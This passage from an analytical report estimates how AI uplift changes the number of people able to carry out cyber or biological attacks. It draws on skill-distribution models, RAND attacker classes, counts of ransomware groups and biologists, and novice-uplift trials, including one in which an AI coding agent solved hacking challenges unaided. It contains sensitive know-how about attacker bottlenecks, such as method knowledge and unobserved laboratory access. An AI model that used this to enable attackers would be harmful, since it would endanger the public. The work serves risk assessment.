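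Such outcomes are also hard to predict. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random in a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, just over half will have at most one rioter, and only about 3% will riot to the last person, as the first crowd in the square did. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to small differences in thresholds, and so more predictable. Attackers' behaviour surely contains some randomness, so one missing person is unlikely to matter as much as in Granovetter's example. But randomness can also let a chain of attacks continue despite a small gap in skill.

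### Conditions that make the curve steep

Any of the following can be enough to make the number of able attackers rise steeply:

- Skill follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is less than about 1.5 capability increments.
- Most would-be attackers form one tight cluster, even if a few experts are far above it.
- Skill has a long upper tail, and each model lowers the required skill by an equal amount that is large compared with the differences among ordinary attackers.
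- An unusually large improvement in AI arrives when the required skill is at the most crowded part of the distribution.
- AI helps weak attackers so much more than strong ones that their effective abilities become nearly equal.
- Most would-be attackers lack the same one thing, such as money or the ability to complete one hard step, and it suddenly becomes available.
- Each success enables at least one more attacker before defenders can respond.

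In all of these cases, a steep rise is more likely if attackers can easily try again and freely choose their targets, because this removes much of the smoothing effect of luck and varied defences.

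## How skill is distributed among real attackers

The evidence on whether real attackers meet any of these conditions is patchy. Hackers leave plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it comes from people who can already carry out attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that estimates of skill come mostly from counting biologists, almost none of whom want to hurt anyone.

### Five classes of hacking operation

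A common scale of hackers' ability comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report, written to help AI companies protect their models from theft, sorts hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
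|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major criminal group, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Leading state, on a top-priority target |

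The maximum budget grows a million-fold from OC1 to OC5, so attackers differ widely in resources. RAND drew up the classes in consultation with experts, as thresholds along a continuum. But it doesn't estimate how many attackers belong to each class, so the classes aren't a measured distribution.

The classes also describe operations rather than people. An experienced hacker who attacks thousands of targets at random counts as OC1, and a capable group counts as OC2 when it goes after a low-priority target. RAND combines funding, expertise, staff and inside access into a single scale, so very different attackers can fall into the same class. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, because defending against either takes a similar investment. An AI model good at hacking would probably help the employee much more than the gang.

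The classes are more informative about required skill. RAND's experts judged that eight of the 38 ways they considered to get at a model's weights were feasible only for OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some methods of stealing research secrets, such as using exposed passwords, were feasible even for amateurs because they depend on defenders' mistakes. Required skill therefore varies widely between attacks, which is an assumption behind the hope that minor harms will give early warning.

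The most skilled attackers are the hardest to observe. According to RAND, most advanced operations go undiscovered for years, so counts of known attacks miss many of them. There may be a lot of these attackers. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Most people at this level can already do serious damage without AI, so they raise the starting point of the aggregate curve more than its slope.

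### Two hundred groups and eight brokers

Murray and colleagues use a working figure of about 200 OC3 groups in their model of ransomware. They base it on one real count and several assumptions. LockBit, a criminal organisation that supplies ransomware to partners called affiliates, had about 190 affiliates at its peak. Murray and colleagues assume the three largest such organisations have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. They then assume a third of these are OC3 groups of about ten people, which gives 233, and round down to 200.

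When they vary that last assumption from 10% to 50%, the number of groups ranges from 70 to 350. They then narrow the 200 to the groups that carry out the specific attack they are modelling, with a best guess of ten and a range of 1 to 40. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a model, but it covers only one class of attacker and doesn't estimate how many people fall just short of that class.

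Notes from the same project's expert workshop also cover initial access brokers, who break into company networks and sell the access to other criminals. According to the notes, the top eight brokers are responsible for 80% of all listings, and the same is "likely" true of ransomware affiliates. The notes give no source for the 80%.

Published data on brokers point the same way. Cyber Daily reported, using data from the security company Rapid7, that two of the 11 brokers active on Exploit, a Russian-language forum, made more than 65% of the offers there over six months. Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025) covers three forums, so the 65% applies to only one of them. With 11 sellers, the figure could also change a lot if one of them moved to another forum or used two names.

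According to the workshop notes, some experts thought the hardest barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate was nontechnical. LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an unknown gang has trouble getting victims to believe its threats. AI doesn't directly provide money or a reputation. The number of able ransomware attackers may therefore level off well before it includes everyone with access to a good model.

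### How unequal hackers' output is

Larger datasets also show that a few people account for much of the activity. *HackerScope* (Islam, Rokon and colleagues, 2020) studied 7,389 authors who had posted malicious software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, over about 11 years. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) covers website defacement (replacing a site's content with a message) around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) analyses discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, divided by the stage of the fraud.

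| Group | Activity counted | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Malware authors on GitHub | 8,644 collections of code | Top 15 authors made about 5% |
| Website defacers | About 275,000 defacements in six months | Top 10 defacers made 30% |
| Dread users sharing fraud techniques | Posts | Top 10% wrote 62.5% |
| Dread users turning fraud into money | Posts | Top 10% wrote 46–50% |

The GitHub figure looks low only because 15 authors are about 0.2% of the total. They made roughly 29 collections each, while the average author made 1.2. Islam and colleagues also scored authors' influence based on who followed whom and who copied, commented on or contributed to whose work. By this measure, 128 authors (1.7%) formed the core of the community.

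The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything. On Dread, it is 0.70 for posts about techniques and 0.52 to 0.55 for the later stages. A tenth of the members in these later groups still write almost half the posts, so *All the Pieces Matter!* overstates their equality by describing them as "egalitarian".

It is tempting to read such figures as evidence of a wide spread of skill and therefore of a gradual rise in risk. But they are also what we'd expect if most people were bunched together at the bottom. If output follows a Pareto distribution with exponent $\beta$, the most active fraction $p$ of people produces a share

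$$p^{\,1 - 1/\beta}$$

of the total. A top tenth that writes 62.5% of the posts implies a $\beta$ of about 1.26. With that exponent, 58% of contributors are within a factor of two of the least active one. If skill had the same shape, one model could enable most would-be attackers at once, as in the example where the fifth release enabled more than 99% of them. To know whether the rise will be gradual, we need to know how much the bottom half differ from each other, and figures about the top tenth don't show that.

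Persistence seems to vary even more than output. Dread users who took part in several stages of fraud were active for a median of more than 200 days, compared with less than one day for everyone else. Part of this gap exists because a person who posts only once can't take part in several stages. Still, it suggests that a large share of people who show some interest in fraud give up, or at least stop posting, almost immediately.

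### Why activity is a poor measure of skill

None of these datasets measures skill directly, and activity is probably an imperfect guide to it, partly because people differ in what interests them. The three most active defacers in the world made fewer than ten attacks on Russia or Ukraine during the war. The second most active attacker of Russian sites first appeared in mid-February 2022, peaked on the day of the invasion and faded within days. These differences probably have much more to do with motive and free time than with skill.

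Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in output, just as small gains in reliability can let an AI model finish many more 32-step attacks. Someone who passes each step 95% of the time completes such an attack more than five times as often as someone who passes each step 90% of the time. But an AI model that raised the weaker attacker's chance of passing each step by five percentage points would close the gap.

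The most skilled hackers may not attack anyone themselves. *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022) divides hackers into three levels, with those who invent new attacks at the top, those who make easy-to-use tools in the middle, and those who use the tools at the bottom. The tool users are often not technical at all, but they are more willing to risk arrest, and they do much of the spending and laundering of stolen money. Police records of who carried out attacks would therefore make hackers as a group look less skilled than they are.

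Counting forum members has the opposite problem, because most may not intend to attack anyone. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) sorts the users of three hacking forums into communities. The largest are for general conversation, such as the "Lounge" on the forum Cracked, which has about 290,000 members. The smallest tend to be specialised and are often illegal. People in the same community share an interest but may differ in skill.

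*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) rates the sophistication of 157 malicious add-ons for AI agents, with 16% classed as basic, 78% as intermediate and 6% as advanced. If their makers' skill had the same distribution, most makers would form one cluster in the middle, with small groups on either side. But a three-level scale can easily put very different add-ons in the same class. The study also rates add-ons rather than people, and one person can make many add-ons or copy someone else's.

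The more basic problem is that these data include only people who have written a tool, defaced a site, sold access or at least joined a discussion. The shape of the aggregate curve depends on the people just below the required skill, who mostly fail and leave little trace. It's like knowing the heights of only those people who meet a basketball team's minimum, and trying to work out how many more would qualify if the team lowered it by five centimetres.

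### Hacking against the conditions for a gradual rise

The broadest evidence on ordinary cybercrime comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, which spans more than 15 years. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses this collection and reviews how the population of cybercriminals has changed. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and often broke into government and company networks. In the 1990s, a larger community of apprentices, the script kiddies whom Schneier describes, formed around them.

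Since the 2000s, criminals have increasingly sold services instead of tools. A customer can now rent a network of hijacked computers or buy access to a company, and in some kinds of cybercrime, criminals employ low-paid workers with almost no technical skill. According to Hughes and colleagues, a key obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses is the boring work of administration, customer management and getting the money out.

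A gradual rise in risk is likely if there are many would-be attackers, their skill varies widely, and no large group is just below the level an attack requires. Hacking clearly has many would-be attackers, and their skill varies widely overall, from people who can barely run a script to intelligence agencies.

Whether many people fall just short of the skill an attack requires depends on the attack. Before AI, criminals had already made phishing and other simple frauds so easy that many people who wanted to commit them probably could. A better model enables relatively few new people to commit these frauds, although it may help existing criminals do more. The many people who rely on other people's tools still lack the skill to attack well-defended companies, and nobody has measured how far short they fall or how much their skill varies.

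The evidence therefore supports a gradual rise in the number of people able to commit common kinds of cybercrime. For the most damaging attacks, it fits two clusters of skill about as well as a smooth spread. Hughes and colleagues exclude state hackers and serious organised crime, so their data can't show how many people are in between. Murray and colleagues' 200 groups would amount to about 2,000 people, but that number is too uncertain to show whether few or many people are in the middle.

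### Counting biologists

The most quoted number for biology is that about 30,000 people in the world could assemble certain viruses. *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of a textbook by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, attributes this number to a 2022 work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt. It describes the number as an expert estimate of how many people had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus.

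The figure of 30,000 counts people who had the laboratory skill in 2022, and the number has presumably grown since then. It is much too high as a count of capable attackers, because it includes people whether or not they have the equipment and materials, could work unnoticed, would know how to cause an outbreak or would ever want to. But it leaves out everyone with slightly less training, so it might be too low as a count of the people AI could bring up to the required level.

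Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two more recent estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and explains the calculation behind each. Matt Sharkey of RAND made one, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute made the other.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 100,000 academic biologists | 400,000–700,000, including industry and technicians |
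| Have the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Have the key knowledge | About a third | 10% |
| Have long-term, unsupervised access to a laboratory | No reduction | 1% |
| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Sharkey thinks including the private sector could multiply the result by 1.5 to 3, which gives 9,000 to 30,000 people. The top of this range, which covers only the United States, equals the older estimate for the whole world.

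The two results differ by a factor of more than 100. According to Olvera, the experts disagreed about how hard it is to turn an assembled genome into a working virus, and about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. The second disagreement affects the results more, so much of the gap comes from opportunity rather than skill. Without the 1% factor for unsupervised access, Montague's result would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's figure for academia, though this is partly a coincidence because the two estimates started from different populations.

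Montague also treats the requirements as independent, but people who know how to do this work are surely more likely than other biologists to work in a laboratory with the right equipment. If all of them did, his result would be ten times higher, at 400 to 700.

These estimates also suggest how many people are just short of being able to carry out an attack. In Sharkey's calculation, 20,000 to 30,000 academics have the practical skill and the equipment, but only a third would work out the method from published research alone. If an AI model explained it to the rest, the number of capable people would triple. In Montague's calculation, the same help could increase the number up to tenfold, but only to 400 to 700, because so few people can work unobserved. In both cases, many people seem to lack the same thing, knowledge of the method, which is one of the conditions for a steep rise in risk.

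But very few of these skilled people are would-be attackers. At an illustrative rate of one person in a million, even 30,000 capable biologists would include an expected 0.03 people with the motive. Tripling that number matters much less than enabling a small fraction of the untrained population, unless trained people are far more likely to have the motive than that rate assumes.

### The record of attempts

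Very few people have attempted a biological attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. She also lists a salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies to damage crops in California and two attempts to send ricin by post, none of which killed anyone.

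One fatal attack in roughly 40 years tells us very little about the underlying rate. If attacks happen at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal attack every seven years to one every 1,600 years.

The record is also too thin to show how skilled would-be attackers are. The anthrax letters were probably the work of an expert, and the attacks that killed nobody needed less skill, which is some evidence that skill matters. But trained people fail too. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that Aum Shinrikyo's members hadn't worked out how or where to release the sarin in their attack. A less clumsy attack could have killed hundreds of people instead of 14. An attacker therefore needs scientific training and also planning ability, which a count of biologists doesn't measure.

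Another approach is to look at people who have shown that they want to kill strangers. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone white man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. If most would-be biological attackers were like this, they would cluster near the bottom of the skill range, as Amodei fears. But it is unclear how many mass shooters would choose a disease over a gun if both were available. People who choose a method that needs little training are also bound to look less skilled than people who choose a difficult one.

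Even novices vary somewhat in ability. In a study by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks using either an AI model or the internet. In each group, 5% to 7% completed the three core tasks. If ability among novices follows a bell curve, a 6% success rate means that the tasks required ability about 1.6 standard deviations above the novice average. Lowering that requirement by one standard deviation would raise the share who succeed to about 29%, and lowering it by two would raise the share to about 67%.

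It is not known how many releases that would take. The volunteers may also have been more or less able than people who want to cause harm, and a real attack would take much longer than a few laboratory tasks. Still, this is one of the few measurements of people below the line, and it suggests that novices don't all have the same threshold, at least when they have to do the work by hand.

### Ability or motive

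The lack of attacks could mean that hardly anyone is able to carry one out, or that hardly any of those who are able want to. The difference matters because AI is much more likely to give people the ability to attack than the motive.

Batalis and Manheim both stress motive. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Olvera adds that diseases are bad weapons. Attackers can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and they can't protect their own side without revealing the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more reliable. She also points out that AI makes those other attacks easier to plan, so it doesn't make disease more attractive.

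This argument works well for people who use violence to get something, such as political concessions. It is much weaker for people who want to kill as many others as possible, because the lack of control that makes a virus useless to an army is no disadvantage to them. Such people are presumably very rare, but the worst scenarios depend on them.

The more people have been able to attack, the more we can infer about motive from the record of attacks. If something has never happened in $n$ person-years, its true rate is probably below about $3/n$ per person per year (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Nobody is known to have carried out a deadly attack with a virus built in a laboratory. If the number of Americans able to do so has been constant for ten years, $n$ for Americans is ten times that number.

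| Able people | Person-years in ten years | Highest yearly rate of attack consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (middle of Sharkey's range) | 80,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 55 (middle of Montague's range) | 550 | 1 in 180 |

If Sharkey is right, thousands of people have had the ability for years without using it, so a lack of motive among skilled people must explain much of the record. If Montague is right, the record is nearly silent about motive. As many as one able person in 180 could have been ready to attack each year without it being surprising that nobody had. The more reassuring estimate of ability is therefore the less reassuring one about what would happen if AI or better equipment made ability common. (Both calculations count only successful attacks. People who tried and failed would make the true rate of attempts higher.)

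Neither calculation applies to people without training. They have never been able to carry out such an attack, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence about whether they would. We also can't infer from skilled people's restraint how unskilled people would behave with skilled help.

### Biology against the conditions for a gradual rise

The conditions for a gradual rise hold much less well for biological misuse than for hacking. There are very few would-be attackers, so even if their skills vary widely, there may be nobody at most skill levels. Large groups also probably fall just short of the skill an attack requires, both among trained biologists who lack one piece of knowledge and among the far more numerous people with no training.

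The best reason to expect a gradual rise anyway is that people who get the same expert advice would still differ in practical skill, equipment, privacy and patience. How much these differences would smooth the rise in risk is unknown.

### The data that matter most

For hacking, the most valuable missing number is how much skill varies among people who can't yet carry out a serious attack. Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws in their software, could help a little because more serious flaws earn larger payments. But they only attract people who are skilled enough to find flaws and willing to stay within the law.

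A better test would give a few hundred amateurs a series of increasingly capable models and record the first model that let each person break into a realistic practice network. This would measure the spread of personal thresholds in capability increments, which the width test in the previous section requires. If most of the amateurs first succeeded with the same model, risk would rise steeply, no matter how unequal forum activity looked.

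For biology, the most important information to gather is how much training failed plotters had, what stopped them and how long they kept trying. Governments hold much of this information and rarely publish it. In a 2026 safety document quoted by Transformer, Anthropic wrote that "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. Even a few dozen well-documented cases would show whether people with some scientific training are nearly absent among would-be attackers or only uncommon. In the rough count of American would-be attackers, their near absence would mean a jump from almost none to 300, while even a small share of them would mean a rise in several steps.

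## Whether AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers

The argument for a gradual rise in risk assumes that differences in attackers' skill will keep mattering once attackers have AI. AI can make those differences matter more or less, so whether the argument continues to hold depends heavily on which attackers each new model helps most. Even an accurate measurement of how much attackers differ in skill could therefore be out of date within a few model releases.

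### Three kinds of help

If AI raises every attacker's ability by the same amount, as in the example of the two groups of ten people, the spread of effective ability between weak and strong attackers stays the same.

AI widens the gap between weak and strong attackers if those who already know more get more out of it. An expert can ask a precise question, spot a mistake in the answer and see what to do next, while a beginner with the same model may do none of these.

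AI help replaces an attacker's skill if the AI does the work itself. An agent that completes an attack from a one-line objective is about as useful to a beginner as to an expert, so the gap between them narrows.

Suppose attacker skill follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares an attacker whose skill is -1 with an attacker whose skill is 1.

| What the AI does | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Gap |
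|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds 2 points for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Adds 2 points plus half the user's skill | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Does 90% of the work, at a level of 3.2 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 0.2 |

When AI helps skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, the number of able attackers rises more gradually. With the wider spread in the third row, help has to increase by 3.8 points instead of 2.6 to raise the able share of the population from 10% to 90%. Help that replaces skill can make the rise steeper.

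### When the model does most of the work

If a model of ability $m$ does a share $w$ of the work, an attacker's effective ability is

$$(1-w)s + wm.$$

The attacker's own skill counts only for the share that is left, so the spread shrinks to $1-w$ of its old size.

Only about one person in 740 could do a task of difficulty 3 without AI. Suppose a model does 90% of the work. At a model ability of 3.2, effective ability averages 2.88 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 12% of would-be attackers can do the task. At 3.47, the average is 3.12 and about 89% can. An improvement of 0.27 therefore enables more than three quarters of would-be attackers. If the model instead raised everyone's ability by the same amount, the same change would take an improvement of about 2.4. If each release added 0.3 points, that would take eight releases instead of one.

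Shrinking the spread isn't enough to make the rise steeper, though. When the model does little of the work, most of each improvement in the model never reaches the task either. In terms of the model's ability, the spread of personal thresholds is

$$\frac{1-w}{w}$$

times the spread of skill. The rise is steeper than under equal help only if the model does more than half the work.

| Share of work done by the model | Improvement needed to go from 10% to 90% able |
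|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.28 |

Suppose the spread of skill in some population of attackers is four capability increments. If the model helps everyone equally, that spread is well above the dividing line of about 1.5 increments. The population falls below the line once the model does more than about 73% of the work.

The share of the work the model does can also change while its ability stays the same, for example when a company turns a chatbot that gives advice into an agent that acts on it. With a model ability of 3.5 in the example above, 0.3% of attackers are able if the model does 30% of the work, 1.2% if it does 60%, 16% at 80% and 93% at 90%. Tracking model ability alone would not explain this increase.

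The formula has two weaknesses. It implies that an expert who hands most of the work to a poor model performs worse, when a real expert would ignore the model. More seriously, it implies that a brilliant model can make up for an incompetent user. That is reasonable if the user only makes small decisions along the way. But if the user must still carry out a separate, essential step, such as laundering the money or growing the cells, the formula overstates how much AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers.

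Nobody has measured $w$ for real attacks. Studies have compared how much AI helps people of different skill levels, with mixed results.

### Nine scenarios without a clear pattern

Murray, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, and colleagues made the widest comparison of attackers at different levels. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state and cover all five of RAND's classes of hacking operation. The researchers estimated the annual damage in each scenario without AI, with the best models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used.

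Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms by groups of about ten experienced criminals. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. Simulated experts also estimated this scenario, and they provided the only estimates of AI's effect in the other eight. They were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst.

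In these estimates, AI does not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. With the models of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing, and fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. Although the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some friction, the falls may be partly an artefact, because the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Such ranges lower the average when the baseline has a long upper tail.

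This is only weak evidence against levelling. The human experts considered only one class of attacker, so every comparison between classes relies on the simulated experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts did. The scenarios also differ in target and method, which could hide a real pattern across attacker levels or create a false one.

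Narrowing the gap between weak and strong attackers would most directly affect the number of actors, which was among the quantities the human experts disagreed about most. They disagreed more about quantities when the AI could solve harder benchmark tasks. For the most capable AI, the simulated experts' opinions ranged from a modest increase in the number of actors to a transformation in who could attempt an attack. They disagreed about whether newcomers were held back by a lack of technical expertise or by a lack of money, organisation and criminal contacts.

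Experts at the workshop also disagreed about whether AI would help only the weaker ransomware groups. Some thought it could raise the average success rate by improving those groups without helping the stronger ones, and that a good enough model would help everyone. Others replied that any established group must already have a certain level of skill, so AI would add little. Even if weaker groups improved, they might make fewer attacks, and ransomware operators tend to give the best-defended targets to their best partners. Narrowing the skill gap could therefore increase the number of competent groups more than it increases the damage.

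The experts estimated that success rates at different stages of the same attack would rise in different ways as AI improved. They expected the rate for breaking in to stay flat, jump and then flatten again. They expected the rate for running malicious software to rise fairly smoothly, and the rate for the final damaging stage to stay flat at first and then rise sharply. If they are right, the same model could give a weak group a lot of help with one stage and almost none with the next.

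These results are for models that are now more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted in one of the two benchmarks. Today's models are probably closer to the study's hypothetical model, for which the estimates are less certain.

### From chatbots to agents

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND had 157 people with different levels of skill attempt three complete simulated attacks. Half of the participants used AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

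RAND cautiously compares this with the "skill-levelling" effects found in other studies. The best-known examples are from ordinary work such as customer support, where AI tended to help the least experienced staff most. But those employees had passed a job interview and had colleagues to correct them, and the studies usually measured average output. An attacker has to complete every step, often alone, so a large improvement in average work may still not produce a successful attack.

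The difference between RAND's two groups could also be due to chance, since most results were not statistically significant. Even if the 157 people had been divided into only two equal tiers, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would have been roughly 25 to 30 points, unless success rates were close to 0% or 100%.

Percentage-point gains alone can't show whether AI helped the novices more, because equal help for both groups could produce the same figures. If half the novices and 90% of the technical participants could have finished without AI, raising everyone's ability by half a standard deviation would have added about 19 points for the novices and 6 for the technical participants, most of whom would have finished anyway.

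Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model act on a computer, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The original participants had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

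This is the best evidence that AI can replace hacking skill. If a prompt without any expertise is enough, differences in expertise can't matter much for that task. The change was also steep by the standard of one or two capability increments. Opus 4.6, used in the retest, came only two Anthropic Opus releases after Opus 4.1, used in the trial. Over those two releases, the difficult attacks went from out of reach for almost everyone to possible for anyone who could install the program.

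But the retest changed both the model and the kind of tool, and it had no human participants. Having to install Claude Code might still stop some people, although a chatbot can help them do it. The targets also had known kinds of weakness and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, against whom an experienced attacker's judgement might matter again.

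### A competition with AI teams

A larger dataset seems to show clearly that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a hacking competition the company held in November 2025. Across all teams, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high with AI. The ratio was 2.3 among the top 10% of teams and 1.69 among the top 5%.

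However, ratios exaggerate levelling because they tend to be largest where success is rare. In the competition, AI teams solved 42.6% of the challenges rated "very easy" and human teams solved 19.1%, a ratio of 2.2. On the harder challenges rated "easy", the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%, a ratio of 3.4. If ability follows a bell curve, the AI teams were ahead by about 0.7 standard deviations in both cases, so the ratio rose by half while their advantage hardly changed. The same effect could make AI look more useful to weak teams than to strong ones.

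The teams also chose whether to use AI, and the company ranked them by their competition results. The top 5% of AI teams (only six teams) were therefore the ones that did best with AI, not necessarily the ones with the most skill beforehand. *Beyond Automation* (2026) avoided both problems by pairing 40 people, mainly by their experience of testing networks for weaknesses, and randomly giving one person in each pair an AI agent. Twenty pairs are still too few to compare beginners with experts precisely.

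Teams with AI had a larger speed advantage among the strongest teams, the opposite of the pattern in solve rates. Among all teams that solved a challenge, those with AI were about 1.4 times as fast as teams without it, but in the top 5% they were 4.1 times as fast. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops. RAND found instead that novices gained more speed, but neither result is strong.

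AI could narrow the gap in which tasks weak and strong attackers can complete while widening the gap in how much damage they do. If AI let weak attackers complete tasks that strong ones could already do, and let strong attackers work four times as fast, there would be more able attackers, but much of the extra harm might still come from the strong ones.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in biology, Active Site's study of 153 novices. The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, and its tasks modelled parts of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

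Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

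Other measures favoured AI slightly. With AI, 68.8% of participants kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without it, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step with AI than without it in 21 of them.

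The trial provides a little evidence on whether AI narrows the gap among novices. People with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the link was almost equally strong in both groups (an odds ratio of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it). If AI had replaced this ability, the second figure should have been nearer 1. There was also no sign that the effect of AI depended on previous experience of biology. Both results are imprecise and cover a narrow range of skill, because nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience could take part.

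On computer-based tasks, novices gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They often scored close to or above human experts. This shows that novices with AI can catch up with experts who work without it, but AI narrows the gap only if experts don't pull further ahead when they use it too.

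An early test by OpenAI suggested that AI might help experts more than novices. In 2024 the company gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students planning tasks related to biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. The effect was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. No similar trial appears to have compared experts and novices in a laboratory, so the evidence for biology doesn't yet show which group AI helps more with the physical work.

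### Who notices a mistake

AI might help experts more than novices, partly because experts can tell when its advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. In the trial, using the AI more didn't clearly improve participants' chances of growing cells, and their belief that it was helping declined over time.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined participants' conversations and notebooks to find out where they had failed. They studied a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then joining them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis counted 56 who requested the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt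 with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the practical step could therefore have been as high as 41%. If all 60 people had received and followed correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who got good advice from the AI may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that the model's poor advice caused some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

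To see why the error rate matters so much, suppose a task needs 20 pieces of advice and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A beginner catches no mistakes, and an expert catches 80% of them.

| Advice that is wrong | Beginner's chance of success | Expert's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 96% |

An AI that is often wrong is much more useful to experts than to beginners, because experts can catch its mistakes. As the AI becomes reliable, that ability loses most of its value and beginners nearly catch up. The same line of models can therefore favour experts at first and later substitute for their skill. In that case, trials with early models would not show the gap narrowing, and the number of capable beginners would rise late and fast.

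*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which most participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but more often handed it whole tasks. Their skill still mattered. People with little or no experience of using AI ran into errors more often than experienced users did (42% against 17%). On difficult challenges, people who knew little about hacking gave the AI too little context and then kept refining a solution that could never work.

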